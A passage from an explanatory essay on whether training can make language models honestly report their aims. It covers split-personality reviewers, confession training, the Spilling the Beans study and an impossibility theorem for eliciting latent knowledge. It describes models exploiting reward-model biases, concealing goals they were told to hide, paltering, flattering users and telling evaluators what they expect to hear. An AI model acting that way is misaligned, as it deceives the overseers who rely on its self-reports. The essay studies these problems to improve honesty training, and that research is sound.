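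The model can name the cause under other conditions. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a second adapter that stays off while the model answers a user. The software then switches the adapter on and inserts a text, such as a reminder that the model is now free of its training and should review its answer honestly. The model writes a review that ends with a pass or a fail. It gave a fail to 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and a pass to 95.3% of the others. Its reviews often gave the reason, for example that it had included a detail "because my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". A version whose training left out reward hacking and related topics did equally well overall.

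An ordinary Llama model given the same answers caught only 46.1% of the bad ones. The reviewer therefore had information that the ordinary model lacked, but it could have come from the documents about the 52 biases, which the ordinary model had never seen, rather than from access to whatever had caused the reviewer's answer. A fairer comparison would use a copy that had seen the documents but had never learned to exploit the biases.

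### Is a list of habits an honest answer?

Suppose the model with the introspection adapter gives a user an accurate list of its habits but leaves out the aim. If the user had asked whether it does anything unusual, the list would be an honest but incomplete answer. It is a poor answer to "What are you trying to do?" because another model with 52 unrelated habits could give the same list. The two models would behave differently once they read that reward models also like, for instance, rhyming answers, because only the one with the aim would have a reason to start rhyming. The aim is useful mainly because it lets a user predict behaviour that isn't on the list.

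Whether the omission is dishonest depends on what the model believes. Its reviews for Dietz and colleagues suggest that it contains the missing information. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that appears both when the model exploits various biases and when it reads the documents about them, so the model does connect its habits to one another. If that connection counts as a belief about its aim, and if the concealment training keeps that belief out of the answer, then the list is a palter, true but misleading. If the adapter simply never learned to report causes, the model is more like a patient who describes every symptom but doesn't know the diagnosis. The experiments so far are consistent with both explanations.

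The model could avoid misleading anyone in either case by adding a sentence such as "I do these things, but I can't tell you whether one aim explains them." The researchers didn't train it to add such a sentence.

If a system has only habits, a list of its habits would be the whole truth. But users can't tell from the list alone whether they are dealing with that kind of system.

### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

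In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for training a model to report on its latest answer instead of its general habits. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, when asked. The confession must list the instructions and objectives the answer should have satisfied, describe how well the answer satisfied each, and mention anything ambiguous. A separate language model judges whether the confession is complete and accurate, and the confession's reward depends only on that judgement. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, confessions took up 25% of the training.

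A confession doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they stole. To see why this could work, suppose that a cheating answer earns 1 point, an accurate confession earns another, and a false denial earns another only if it fools the judge, which happens with probability f. If confessing cancelled the first point, it would leave the model with 1 point, while denial would earn 1 + f on average, which is more whenever the judge can be fooled. If the model keeps the first point, confessing earns 2, which is more than 1 + f unless the judge is certain to be fooled.

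The researchers ran 12 evaluations designed to bring out different kinds of misbehaviour. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved. Five evaluations tested for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, and produced these overall results.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not make anything up | 11% | 42.2% |

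These figures, which add up to slightly less than 100%, imply that the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but also that about 22% of its confessions were false. OpenAI's researchers argue that a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for all possible faults. If the judge accepts admissions more readily than denials, training might also encourage the model to admit faults that aren't there.

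A model can't confess to something it doesn't recognize as wrong. The newsletter attributes every missed confession to confusion and none to deliberate concealment. OpenAI says only that models are more likely to fail to confess when the original mistake came from confusion than when the misbehaviour was intentional.

The confession also covers the objectives that the answer *should* have satisfied, which may differ from what the model was optimizing for. A model that flatters users because training rewarded flattery could truthfully report that it had followed every instruction. The judge could check that report against the instructions and the answer, but couldn't infer from them what the model was optimizing for.

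Some evidence suggests that training a model in one kind of honesty also makes it more honest about its aims, at least when the aim is explicit. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors, and it then admitted to secret goals that its instructions told it to hide. Its answers about whether it had such a goal scored 0.98 out of 1, up from 0 before the training. But the model could read those goals in its prompt, which it couldn't do with a goal learned in training.

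### Why correct feedback can't guarantee honesty

Apart from SAR, all these methods adjust a model according to what it writes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training of this kind has a limit. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a capable AI system to report what it believes about facts that the people asking can't observe. For a question about a fact Y, they define

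honest answer = the value y with the highest P_agent(Y = y | x)

where x is what the agent observes and P_agent is the probability according to its own model of the world. A truthful answer, as in Evans and colleagues' definition, matches the actual value of Y.

For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding true answers seems like a good way to get honest ones, but an evaluator has to decide which answers are true. In practice, the agent gets 1 point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. It can get full marks by reporting what it believes or by predicting what the evaluator will believe. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does the second an evaluation simulator.

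Suppose an agent is trained to say whether computer programs are correct. An engineer labels 1,000 programs without error, and the agent earns a point for each label it matches. An honest agent that understands the programs would earn 1,000 points, but so would an agent that predicts the engineer's verdicts. If both agents then see a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent will call it faulty and the other will call it correct. The training scores gave no reason to prefer either agent, even though every label was right.

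The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose the evaluator never errs on the training cases but would err in at least one situation outside them, and the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. The method may then produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator does err in training, in a way the agent can learn to predict, a related theorem shows that every agent capable enough to earn the highest possible reward is a simulator.

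The proofs apply to idealized agents that choose the best policy under every change of circumstances considered. The proofs also assume that each question is about the value of a definite variable, that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the world, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Real systems don't meet these conditions exactly, but relaxing them seems unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee.

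Friedl and colleagues include the words "with certainty" in their summary of the theorem, so a method that produced an honest agent 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with it. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training produces the simulator instead, and real training methods favour some solutions over others, for example because those are easier to reach from the model's existing abilities. If reporting one's own belief is simpler than modelling a human evaluator, honesty might be the usual outcome. But nobody can tell from good training scores whether honesty is the usual outcome, or whether a particular model is honest.

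The argument's restriction to behaviour also matters, because a method that looked inside the agent might find a difference between consulting its own model of the program and consulting its model of the engineer, even where both lead to the same answer. SAR's training uses internal activity, so this argument doesn't rule it out. But using internal activity doesn't make SAR's reports honest, since some of their content is invented.

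Developers can also give the evaluator an advantage, for example by planting a flaw that most reviewers would miss. The evaluator then knows the right answer, and an agent that predicts what an ordinary reviewer would say is marked wrong. Introspection adapters rely on the same idea, since the researchers planted the habits themselves. This prevents some errors, but the adapter could still learn to describe the sort of habit that researchers plant rather than the one the model has. The adapter tends to report habits from its training set that the model doesn't have, which looks a little like this problem but may just be poor accuracy.

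### From facts about the world to a model's own aim

Friedl and colleagues consider questions about the agent's environment, such as whether a program is correct or whether the sun was shining. Their formal model treats goals separately, as something the agent maximizes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover questions about the agent's own aim. One could try to extend it to them by adding a variable G for what the agent steers towards.

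The discouraging half of the theory still applies after this change, because it rests on a more general result. If two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, a training method that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. "Report your actual aim" and "report the aim that your developers believe you have" earn the same feedback whenever the developers are right. The two goals require different reports when the developers are wrong, for instance when a model has learned to seek reward and its developers think it aims to help. Developers are also in a weaker position than the engineer was, because a program can be checked line by line, whereas watching behaviour that fits several aims doesn't reveal which one the model has.

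Honest and truthful answers coincide for a capable agent because it needs an accurate model of its environment to do well, but it doesn't need an accurate model of its own aim. The CoinRun agent could run to the end of the level without representing that it was doing so. Better performance therefore gives no assurance that a system's beliefs about its aim are true. Training that rewards answers about the aim can also change the aim itself, a problem that doesn't arise with questions about the weather.

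The theorem also assumes that every question refers to something in the agent's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in that model. If a system contains no representation of an aim, "What is the value of G?" is a question about such a variable, and perfect feedback wouldn't supply it.
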